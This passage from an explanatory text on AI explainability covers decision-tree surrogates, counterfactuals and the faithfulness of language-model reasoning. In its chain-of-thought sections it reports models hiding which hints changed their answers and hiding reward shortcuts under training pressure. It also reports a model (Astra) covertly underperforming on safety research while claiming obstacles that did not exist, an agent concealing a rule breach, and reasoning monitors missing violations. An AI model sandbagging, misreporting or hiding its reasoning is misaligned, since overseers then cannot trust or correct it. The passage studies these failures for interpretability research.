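where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after action $a$, and $V(s)$ is the total if the network chooses. Suppose the robot is at the kerb and a van is coming. Waiting is worth 10 and driving out is worth −90, so the weight is 100. On an empty pavement, the best action might be worth 10 and the worst 8, for a weight of 2. The tree then gets 50 times as much practice per situation at the kerb.

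The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and were about a tenth the size of those from DAGGER, an earlier method without the weights. They earned perfect rewards on the video game Pong, a simplified version of it, and a task of balancing a pole on a cart. For Pong, the tree received the positions of the ball and paddles instead of the pixels on the screen. A delivery robot would likewise need a perception network to identify objects for its tree. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best available trade-off between size and performance.

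Bastani and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the new policy can be than the network, but their proof covers a related algorithm, Q-DAGGER. Q-DAGGER requires a kind of training that doesn't exist for decision trees, so VIPER is a heuristic. People can, however, prove things about the finished tree. In the simplified Pong, a solver checked whether the ball could ever get past the paddle. It found a case in which the tree would lose, even though the tree had a perfect record in play. Making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem.

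In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues, who had introduced LIME, published a method called anchors that finds a rule for a single decision. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same output, whatever the values of the other features. The software starts with no conditions and adds one at a time. It tests each candidate rule by running the model on altered cases that meet the conditions and measuring the share that get the same output as the original, called the precision. It stops when there is high statistical confidence that the precision is above a chosen level, such as 95%, and it gives priority to rules that apply to many cases.

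In symbols, a set of conditions $A$ is an anchor for the case $x$ if

$$P\bigl(f(z)=f(x)\mid z\text{ meets }A\bigr)\ge 0.95$$

The result depends on where the altered cases $z$ come from. The three-input network from the earlier sections classifies the crossing as blocked only if the object's shape, distance and movement are all present. Suppose the altered cases are drawn from past street scenes, in which 96% of person-shaped objects at this distance were moving. "A person's shape at this distance" then has a precision of 96% and counts as an anchor for "blocked". An engineer who relied on this anchor would expect the network to classify the crossing as blocked when it sees the coat on the railing, but it doesn't, because the coat isn't moving.

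A formal abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the output, where removing any feature would lose the guarantee. Huang and Marques-Silva used these sets to define relevance when they criticised Shapley values. To find one, the software holds every feature at its actual value and then releases them one by one. Each time, a solver checks whether any values of the released features could change the output. If so, the software holds the feature it just released at its actual value again.

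For the pedestrian, releasing any of the three inputs could bring the score below 0.80, so the explanation of "blocked" contains all of them. For the coat, the solver can release shape and distance without the score ever reaching 0.80, so the explanation contains only the lack of movement. This guarantees that the network treats anything that doesn't move as a clear crossing, including a pedestrian who is standing still. The engineer could easily miss this serious fault in a list of scores.

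The procedure needs one check per feature, but each check covers every possible combination of the released values. This is easy for eight combinations or for a decision tree, but very hard for a large network. The resulting set may also be long, and releasing the features in a different order may produce a shorter one.

| | VIPER | Anchors | Abductive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A trained policy, its reward estimates and an environment | One case, a model to run and a source of altered cases | One case and a complete description of the model |
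| Output | A decision tree for all situations | One if-then rule | A set of features |
| Guarantee | None that the tree matches the network, but people can prove properties of the tree | The rule holds for a chosen share of altered cases, with high confidence | The output cannot change while these features keep their values |
| Main cost | Many runs in the environment, and trees too large to read | Many runs of the model | A proof for every feature |

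### Traces from the specification of a machine

Engineers often specify how a machine should behave before they build it, and the specification can also be used to explain what the machine does. In *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*, Schwammberger and Klös (2022) derive explanations from timed automata. A timed automaton is a diagram of the states a system can be in, with arrows for the possible changes between them. Clocks and conditions on the arrows determine when each change may or must happen.

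Their example is a self-driving car that wants to turn at a junction. It broadcasts a priority, which rises the longer it waits, and compares it with the priorities of other cars. After a fixed time it may prepare to turn, provided that its path is free and no other car has a higher priority. The method turns this diagram into an explanation model in four steps:

1. Link every action to the conditions on its arrow and to the time limits of the state it starts from. Then search backwards for all the chains of conditions that could lead to the action.
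2. Remove actions that don't matter for the purpose, such as updating a counter of aborted turns.
3. Remove what the audience doesn't need. For a passenger, only starting and aborting a turn remain.
4. Add meanings that the diagram lacks. "Another priority exceeds ours by the margin *s*" becomes "an emergency vehicle has right of way".

When the car aborts a turn, software compares the recorded events with the model to find which chain applied. This can reveal reasons that don't appear in a list of events, such as the car starting its turn simply because enough time has passed.

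The explanations are reliable only if the specification covers everything the system can do and describes it correctly. Schwammberger and Klös assume that it does, and they describe the process but do not implement it. A real machine can depart from its specification. If the specification of the Uber test car had included emergency braking, an explanation model would have linked the detected danger to braking, even though emergency braking was disabled in the actual car. An accident investigator should therefore start from the log of what ran, then check where it differs from the specification.

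### Whether a trace is faithful by construction

People often regard rule traces as faithful by construction, because they come from the same process as the decision. Swartout argues that programmers who write explanations by hand can change the code and forget to update the text, whereas software that derives explanations from the code keeps the two consistent. This argument holds for the robot's two rules as long as the log is complete.

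Even in MYCIN, rule tracing covered only part of the program. The explanation software read the rules but not the interpreter, which decided which rules to try and when. Scott and colleagues explain that programmers built their own knowledge of the interpreter into the explanation routines. If someone had changed the interpreter, explanations based on that knowledge could have become false without warning. NEOMYCIN's developers had a similar problem with actions hidden inside ordinary functions, and they rewrote two such functions as tasks so that the software could explain them.

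The argument fails for a surrogate. A path through a tree from VIPER is a faithful trace of the tree, but if the robot still runs the network, the tree did not produce the decision. The simplest remedy is to let the tree control the robot, as Bastani and colleagues intended. A language model's written reasoning may likewise not be what produced its answer.

A faithful trace can also include conditions that made no difference to the decision. Suppose a robot's decision tree first tests whether it is dark and then, in both branches, whether the crossing is blocked. Every trace will include the light test, although the robot would have done the same either way. An abductive explanation would leave out the light test, but it would not describe all the steps the software took.

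Length is another limit. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that although VIPER's trees always yield the rules behind an action, people can't work through the deep ones themselves. This applies more to the whole tree than to a single decision. A tree with 999 nodes has 500 endpoints, too many to keep in mind, but each path has only about nine tests if the tree is well balanced. A lopsided tree can have paths with several hundred. An engineer may therefore be able to follow why the robot took the footbridge today but not predict what it will do tomorrow.

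Developers have tried several ways of shortening traces, each based on a guess about what the reader doesn't need. Southwick describes two early systems. BLAH left out everything below a chosen depth in the chain of reasoning. TEIRESIAS let users omit highly certain rules, on the assumption that these were common knowledge. Both of the delivery robot's rules are completely certain, so such a filter could delete the whole explanation. Neither system's filter would single out the one condition the passer-by needs, because neither takes account of what she expected the robot to do.

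## The written reasoning of language models as a trace

Suppose a language model replaces rules 1 and 2 in the delivery robot. Before acting, it might write that someone is on the crossing, that the wait will be 45 seconds and that the footbridge is therefore quicker. Researchers call such text a chain of thought (CoT), and it looks much like a rule trace. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that build on chains of thought also treat them as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

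In the rule-based robot, the entries in the trace are steps of the computation, and rule 2 can't fire until rule 1 has set the crossing to "blocked". A language model produces text one token at a time, calculating each token from the prompt and everything it has written so far. A sentence about the wait can therefore affect the decision that follows, much as notes on paper help a person with long division. But the model still has the camera image when it writes "take the footbridge", and its internal calculations may have made that choice more likely before it wrote anything. In that case the reasoning is only a justification. The text could be identical either way, so researchers have to experiment on the model to find out whether the reasoning affected the decision.

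### Hint experiments

The most common experiment uses a multiple-choice question. The tester records the model's answer, then asks again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The tester then checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues published an influential early result in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They compared sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature (described in the blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*), such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an opinion attributed to an authority (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). These features changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their reasoning.

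In April 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers and, according to Young, mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length doesn't show that an explanation is complete.

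Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and the table shows how often they acknowledged the hint in those cases.

| Hint | Share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
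| Data attached to the question contains an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The average faithfulness rate was 69.7%, with individual models between 39.7% and 89.9%, and larger models did not do clearly better. These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but the two sets aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was more generous or the provider had updated the model. A second method of judging the same answers gave an average of 82.6%. A supplier who advertises a single faithfulness rate should therefore have to state which hints and which judging method produced it.

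Operators also need to store the model's reasoning along with its final answer. Reasoning models write the reasoning first, and many products show users only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a hint changed the answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. In another 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. An operator who stores only the robot's final message would lose most of these acknowledgments.

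A model's internal numbers are sometimes as informative as its text. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, small classifiers that take those numbers as input. Before a model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted whether it would use a hint as accurately as another language model did after reading the full text.

### Omitting a cause and inventing one

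A model that doesn't mention a hint may still describe the rest of its reasoning correctly. Suppose a sign at the kerb recommends the footbridge and makes the robot's model give more weight to the wait. If the model writes only about the wait, its text is true but leaves out the sign, which changed the decision. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, call this incompleteness and argue that hint experiments wrongly count it as unfaithfulness.

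In Zaman and Srivastava's own hint experiment, at least 80% of the texts from three small models counted as unfaithful. They then put those texts through two other tests. In the first, they replaced the whole text with three dots, which changed the answer for more than 20% of the texts in many settings and for as many as 60% in one. The second test, which Tutek and colleagues devised in 2025, alters the model's weights so that it unlearns a single reasoning step. If the answer then changes, the step presumably reflected something the model relied on. For one of the models, at least half the texts they could test this way contained such a step. They also found that hints can influence an answer partly through the text, even when the text never mentions them.

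In a further experiment, they generated 128 responses to each question and kept the $n$ that switched to the hinted answer. If $c$ of these mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen responses mentions it is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For the professor's opinion, one model came close to 90% with 16 responses, but the other two stayed below 50%. More attempts hardly helped when the hint was in the question's data or in a pattern of black squares, so the models may have been unable or unlikely to report those influences.

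Even the 90% is less reassuring than it sounds, because if each response had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it about 89% of the time. An accident investigator has only the one text that the robot wrote before the accident. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't prove the rest of the text false, but if she is trying to learn why the robot changed its route, a text that leaves out the sign can still mislead her.

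### Editing the steps

Another way to test the reasoning is to change it and see whether the answer changes too. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four such tests that Lanham and colleagues developed in 2023. The table applies them to the robot.

| Test | What the tester does | What she expects if the robot depends on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Asks for a decision without any reasoning | The decision may change |
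| Adding mistakes | Changes "45 seconds" to "5 seconds" | The robot waits at the kerb |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords each step without changing its meaning | The decision stays the same |
| Filler | Replaces the reasoning with meaningless tokens | The decision may change |

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) used a stricter version of the second test. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps and corrupted one step, for instance by changing a number or inserting a false claim. They then deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model from Google.

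| Questions | Correct answers before any editing | Edited cases in which the model followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge of academic subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model seems to depend more on its written reasoning when the questions are harder. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the school mathematics questions had altered numbers, while the others had false claims. But when Jia and Mu altered numbers in harder arithmetic problems, the model followed the error in 64.5% of cases, so the kind of edit doesn't explain the difference.

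An edit can show that the answer depends on the text, but not that the text correctly describes the calculation inside the model. Nor does an unchanged answer show that the model ignored the text, since it may have noticed the error and corrected it. Jia and Mu had another language model separate these corrections from cases in which the error was ignored. Among the cases that didn't end in a wrong answer, the share it classed as "ignored" ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions.

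### Tasks that require written reasoning

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, by the AI evaluation group METR, argues that researchers should think of a chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than a narrative, because models use it for work that needs memory or planning. A hint that gives away the answer requires no such work, so a model can use it without writing anything down. METR changed Anthropic's experiments so that the models had to reason in writing to use the hint. The models' reasoning was then almost always faithful, according to PulseAugur's summary, *AI chain-of-thought reasoning is informative for safety analysis despite unfaithfulness*.

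Jia and Mu's results fit this view, and so does a finding about Gemini 4 Argon, a large model that Google released in October 2026. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi concludes from Google's safety tests that Argon can often keep its intentions out of its reasoning, but does worse on hard tasks when it does.

A model's written reasoning is good evidence about the steps it has to work out, but weaker evidence about its motives. If a delivery robot has to fit ten deliveries into an afternoon, its model may need to write out the times, and an engineer can probably rely on that part of the text. The model doesn't need to write down that it prefers to avoid crossings. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (thezvi) describes a possible case of this. OpenAI noticed that when its model Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles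 that didn't exist. In a matched test, Astra met about 10% of the grading criteria when OpenAI presented the task as safety research and about 16% when it presented the task as capabilities work. In most of the sessions where OpenAI first noticed the problem, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitoring software did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. One of the researchers said they had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic.

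The range of tasks that require written reasoning is also shrinking. OpenAI found that more capable models tend to be better at reasoning without writing and at controlling what they write. Pachocki (2026) concludes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. Safety researchers had already complained in September that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). The robot's choice between a crossing and a footbridge is simple enough that a current model could probably make it without writing anything, so the robot's text about that choice deserves little trust without further tests.

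### Penalties on written reasoning

Developers can make a model's written reasoning less reliable by training on it. During much of a model's training, software scores its attempts at a task and adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Models sometimes find shortcuts that score well without doing the task properly. If the software also deducts points for reasoning that discusses a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by using it without mentioning it.

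Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. But features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

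Google also looked at a comparable run in which the scoring software had no access to the reasoning. In that run, the model's reasoning mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty, which nobody had meant to apply, was probably the cause. The penalized run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, and the reasoning still mentioned 63.6% of the model's shortcuts at the end.

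Google's policy is to avoid training directly against the software that monitors its models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for doing this by mistake more than once. Developers also have a reason to do it deliberately. OpenAI's paper *CoT Monitoring* found that a small amount of such training can produce more capable and better-behaved agents. A delivery company might be similarly tempted to penalise its robot for writing that a pedestrian will stop if the robot keeps driving, but the robot might then keep driving without writing this down.

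### Logs of what an agent did

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are other programs such as a route planner. The software around the model runs each call and can record the call and its result. For example, the software company GitLab (2026) advertises an audit trail of every action by agents on its platform. The robot's log might contain three entries.

| Entry | Tool call | Result |
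|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect objects | "Person on crossing", 0.90 |
| 2 | Predict the wait | 45 seconds |
| 3 | Set route to footbridge | Accepted |

The surrounding software writes this log, so the model can't simply leave out a call or invent one, as it can in its reasoning. But the log doesn't record the reason for the third entry. It would look the same if the model had chosen the footbridge because of the sign at the kerb.

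A model's written reasoning can supply information missing from the log. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent that broke an explicit rule and concealed this from the user. A log could have shown the breach, but only the reasoning showed that the model had recognised the rule and a permitted alternative beforehand.

Reading a model's reasoning as well as its actions doesn't always help. The UK's AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model look for violations by another in a simulation. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it had only the log of actions and 51% when it also had the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't explained why or published the number of cases. The monitor may have accepted plausible excuses, as a human investigator might. In other researchers' tests, reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not.

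She can guard against this by comparing the two records. If the model cited a wait of 45 seconds but never called the tool that predicts it, the figure must have come from somewhere else. If the call is in the log, she can run the decision again several times with the tool returning 20 seconds instead. If the robot still takes the footbridge every time, the long wait probably wasn't why it chose that route, even if the model gave that as its reason.

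## Contrastive explanation of a single prediction

A contrastive explanation answers "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact (what happened) and Q is the foil (what didn't), and it gives only what made the difference. It depends on what the reader expected the system to do, unlike a rule trace or a language model's written reasoning, which is the same for every reader.

For example, the engineer might ask why the robot's perception network scored the pedestrian higher than it would score the coat on the railing. Shape has the highest Shapley value for the pedestrian, but the coat has the same shape and is the same distance away, so her movement explains the higher score.

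### Fact and foil

In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton argues that people explain an event by giving its cause. But events have many causes, and most of them make poor explanations. A fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but normally only the spark explains it.

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton argues that the right cause depends on the foil. During a famine in India, a farmer may blame the drought, while an official at the World Health Organization may blame the government for not storing enough food. The farmer is explaining why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, and the official is explaining why India has one when other countries with a drought do not.

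Lipton therefore requires a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. This improves on a similar rule by the philosopher David Lewis, who asked for a cause of P that would not have caused Q if Q had happened. For example, Lewis said he went to Monash University rather than Oxford because Monash invited him. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would no longer explain his choice. It would still satisfy Lewis's rule, since it could not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would fail Lipton's because the Oxford invitation is its counterpart.

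Contrastive explanations are useful for repairs. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke. A complete list of the smoke's causes would include many that the car needs to run, and a mechanic who removed one of those would only stop the engine. He is better off asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

The computer scientist Tim Miller brought these ideas into AI research with *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. People mostly ask why when something surprises them, so they already have a foil in mind. They rarely expect a complete list of causes and usually accept one or two, which they select with some bias. They also find statistics unsatisfying without a cause to explain them. For example, telling a refused loan applicant that people like her often default probably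 doesn't explain much to her.

People often leave the foil unstated, which makes contrastive explanation difficult for software. Miller gives the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, which being hot would explain equally well. A listener can often infer the foil from tone or context, but a program may have to guess or ask.

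Miller's conclusion that people request only contrastive explanations is probably too strong. He cites the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some questions have no foil and require an unbroken chain of causes. An accident investigator, for example, needs the whole chain, not just the one difference that would satisfy a passer-by.

### Contrastive and counterfactual questions

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a simple formula, in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who reaches 10:

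$$\text{score}=0.5\times\text{income}-0.8\times\text{debt}$$

An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 7, and the lender refuses her. Her colleague, with an income of 40 and a debt of 12.5, scores exactly 10 and gets the loan.

If she asks why the lender refused her rather than her colleague, she is asking a contrastive question about what happened. His higher income adds 5 points and his higher debt subtracts 2, so the answer is his income, despite his debt. Lipton admitted that his rule doesn't settle what to do when several differences work against each other. Here we can use the formula to weigh the differences, but a network's inputs can interact, which may make it impossible to separate their effects so neatly.

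If she asks what would have made the lender approve her, she is asking a counterfactual question, which is a question about something that did not happen. One answer is an income of 36 with the same debt. Those figures may not belong to any real person.

People easily confuse foils with counterfactuals because both involve something hypothetical. For Miller, the foil is an outcome that didn't occur, such as approval, while a counterfactual removes or changes a cause, such as the low income. In a second paper, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), which has the same title as Lipton's, Miller complains that most software for answering "why not?" questions is only counterfactual, because it doesn't explicitly use the difference between fact and foil. He knew of no AI research on questions that compare two actual cases, although some intensive-care clinicians had wanted to see past patients with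 similar symptoms who might have had different diagnoses.

Stepin (2023), in *Argumentative Conversational Agents for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, takes the opposite view, that counterfactuals for a classifier are inherently contrastive because they set one class against another. For the credit formula this is mostly a dispute about words, since subtracting the applicant's record from the altered one gives the difference. But an advantage of comparing the applicant with the colleague is that the colleague's record is certainly possible, whereas software that invents an altered record has to ensure that it is.

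### Searching for the smallest change

The standard counterfactual method comes from Wachter and colleagues' *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted an explanation that a lender could give a customer without describing the inner workings of its model. Each explanation identifies the input values that led to the model's score, and other values for those inputs that would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed the same. The Court of Justice mentioned explanations of this kind in C-203/22.

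To find one, the software looks for an altered input $x'$ that gives the desired output $y'$ and is as close as possible to the real input $x$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $f$ is the model, $d$ measures distance, and $\lambda$ sets how much the output matters compared with the distance. This search reverses training by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the input, and ordinary training software can carry it out:

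1. Start from random values for the inputs.
2. Adjust the inputs to minimise the expression with a small $\lambda$.
3. Increase $\lambda$ and repeat until the output is close enough to the target.
4. Start again from other random values, and keep the closest result.

In the credit case, the distance can be the total change in income and debt, each divided by its typical spread among applicants. Suppose the spreads are 10 for income and 3 for debt. With $\lambda=1$, the search gives an income of 35.8 and a score of 9.9. With $\lambda=10$, it gives 35.98 and 9.99, so the income approaches 36 as $\lambda$ increases.

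The spreads determine which answer wins. The applicant is 3 points short, and each of these changes would add them:

| Change | Distance in thousands of euros | Distance in typical spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises by 6 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Debt falls by 3.75 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| Income rises by 3 and debt falls by 1.875 | 4.875 | 0.925 |

With raw distances, the software advises her to pay off debt. With spreads, it advises her to earn more, because incomes vary so much between applicants that a change of 6 is relatively small. But a large spread among applicants doesn't mean any one of them can easily raise her income. Wachter and colleagues describe their distance only as a sensible first choice, to be refined for each subject and task.

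They divide by the median absolute deviation, which is the median gap between people's values and the middle value, so a few extreme incomes have little effect on it. They also add up plain differences instead of squaring them, because squaring favours small changes spread over many inputs. In the credit case, squared raw distances would produce the awkward advice to earn 1.69 more and owe 2.70 less, while plain differences would produce advice to change only one input.

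Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance measure matters with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With raw squared distances, and race limited to its two real values, the answers included impossible earlier grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. With absolute differences scaled by median deviations, only the exam score and race changed, and both Black students in the example had their race changed to white.

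That is good evidence that the network used race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that the network ignored it, because each counterfactual shows only some of what a decision depends on. An auditor who collected the letters a lender sent to its customers could miss discrimination.

A counterfactual is correct about the model's output, since the software runs the actual model on the altered input. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) contrasts this with LIME, whose surrogate can misrepresent the model. But the guarantee covers only the altered input that was tested. With the credit formula, an applicant who would be approved at an income of 36 would also be approved at 37. A complicated network might approve her at 36 and refuse her at 37, and it would still be true that an income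 of 36 would get her approved.

### Many equally good answers

A common objection is that there is no single right counterfactual. In the credit case, countless combinations of income and debt score exactly 10, and which one is closest depends on the distance measure chosen. Advice to earn more doesn't help an applicant whose salary is fixed, even if it is the closest counterfactual by that measure.

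Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several different answers. Mothilal and colleagues built a tool for this, DiCE, which searches for a whole set $c_1,\dots,c_k$ at once:

$$\arg\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\;\frac1k\sum_{i}\mathrm{loss}\bigl(f(c_i),y\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i}\mathrm{dist}(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det(K)$$

The loss is small when an answer gets the desired outcome $y$, and the middle term keeps the answers close to the real input. The last term rewards variety, measured by the determinant of $K$, a table with an entry $1/(1+\mathrm{dist}(c_i,c_j))$ for every pair of answers. The determinant is close to zero when two answers are nearly the same. For two answers at distance $D$, it equals $1-1/(1+D)^2$. DiCE averages distances over the features, so "income 36" and "debt 6.25" are 0.925 apart and have a determinant of 0.73. For "income 36" and "income 36.5", it is only 0.05.

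Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about income, credit and bail. Nearly all its answers were valid, meaning they changed the outcome, even when the researchers requested ten at a time. Simpler methods returned more duplicates or failures as the number of requested answers grew. However, varied answers are further from the real input. Users can also set limits, such as a maximum income, or rule out changes to a feature.

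The study had no human participants and used a very simple model in place of a person. This model classified a new case by whether the case was closer to the original input or to one of the counterfactuals. With at most ten counterfactuals, it imitated the real model near the original input about as well as LIME did with 5,000 samples. This shows that a few examples contain a lot of information, but people may not use them as efficiently as the simple model did.

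Some of DiCE's answers were impossible or alarming to follow. In one, a 22-year-old woman would be predicted to earn more than $50,000 if she had a master's degree and were 65, married and male. Such answers come from patterns in the data, and an engineer looking for bias would want to see them, but a customer would not. The lender therefore has to decide which answers to pass on, and it could leave out the embarrassing ones. Letting the applicant set the limits herself reduces this risk and gives the software information about which alternatives matter to her.

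### Keeping the altered input plausible

The search can produce unhelpful explanations for images. Wachter and colleagues point out that finding the closest image with a different label is essentially the same task as making an adversarial example, an image changed so slightly that people barely notice, but which gets a completely different answer from the network. If the engineer ran a plain search on the robot's camera image, she might learn that the network would have labelled the crossing clear if a few hundred pixels had been very slightly darker. This would be true, and possibly important for security, but it would not help her understand how the network recognises pedestrians.

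In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) present the contrastive explanations method, which explains a prediction by finding two things. A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that is enough by itself for the same classification. A pertinent negative is something absent from the input, a minimal addition that would change the classification. The terms come from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of phlegm and chills points to flu.

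For the pertinent negative, the software looks for an addition $\delta$ to the input $x_0$ that minimises

$$c\,f(x_0,\delta)+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\gamma\,\lVert x_0+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x_0+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

The first term falls as another class overtakes the original one. The next two keep the addition small and limited to a few pixels. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Because it was trained on real images, it tends to rebuild unrealistic ones poorly, so the term penalizes the difference between the image and its reconstruction.

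In one example, the network classifies a handwritten digit as a 3. The pertinent negative is a short horizontal line near the top, which would turn the digit into a 5. A person can recognise such a line, but not scattered pixels. For the coat on the railing, the pertinent negative would be movement.

The autoencoder needs enough data to learn what real inputs look like. Dhurandhar and colleagues used one for the digits but had too few brain scans to train one for their medical test. Using an autoencoder doesn't make pertinent negatives a separate kind of explanation. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual, so the same software can do both.

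More recently, researchers have tried changing the model instead of the search. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) trains a model so that its counterfactuals are plausible and respect limits on what people can change. This could help a developer who is still building a perception network, but not an investigator after an accident.

### Advice that people can follow

Many refused applicants want a counterfactual because they hope to change the decision. Researchers call advice on how to do so algorithmic recourse. This advice must account for how one change leads to others, which a counterfactual that holds everything else constant fails to do.

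*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows that the advice can overstate the change an applicant needs to make. In its example, a hypothetical lender adds an applicant's salary to five times her bank balance and requires a total of $225,000. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls short, and the closest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because the $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance.

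The advice can also fail. Suppose the applicant in the credit case finds a job that pays 36, as the software recommended, but has to borrow 2 to buy a car for the commute. Her debt is now 12 and her score is 8.4, so the lender refuses her again. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing just the recommended features generally produces the promised result only if those features don't affect any others.

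They propose searching over actions instead of feature values. The software looks for the easiest action that would lead the model to approve the person, after accounting for all the action's consequences. This requires equations for how each feature affects the others, and the features must have no hidden common causes. Somebody might roughly estimate the equations for income and debt, but doing so for the dozens of features in a real credit model seems out of reach for now.

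Wachter and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They considered accurate causal models too difficult to build and explain to the public, and they wanted explanations to serve purposes besides advice, such as checking whether the lender's data are right. If the applicant learns that a debt of 6.25 would have been enough, and she knows that she owes only 6, she has found an error in her record and can contest the decision. She does not need to know how her debt affects her other circumstances, so the causal objection is serious for recourse but not for contesting a decision.

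Mothilal and colleagues offer an easier but partial solution, which is to generate counterfactuals as usual and then discard any that break a known rule. For instance, nobody can gain a degree and become younger. This removes impossible answers, but the applicant would still have had no warning about the car.

### When the lender retrains the model

Recourse takes time. If the applicant spends a year raising her income to 36, the lender may have retrained its model on new data by then. A small change in the weight on income, from 0.5 to 0.48, would give her a score of 9.28, and she would be refused the loan despite having done exactly what the lender advised. The closest counterfactual is especially fragile because it lies right at the pass mark.

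This problem can arise even without retraining. Many different models can fit the same data almost equally well, and an answer that works for one of them can fail for another. *ElliCE* (2026) therefore searches for answers that hold across an approximation of the whole set of such models. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) argues that most earlier methods give little insight into where such answers are likely to be found.

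Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested counterfactuals from six methods designed to withstand model changes and two ordinary ones, including Wachter's. They checked the same counterfactuals against eight kinds of changed model, with 1,000 changed models for each of four datasets. On breast tumour data, 96% of the counterfactuals from Wachter's method remained valid after small random changes to the network's weights, but only 50% did after the researchers retrained the network on the same data from a different random start.

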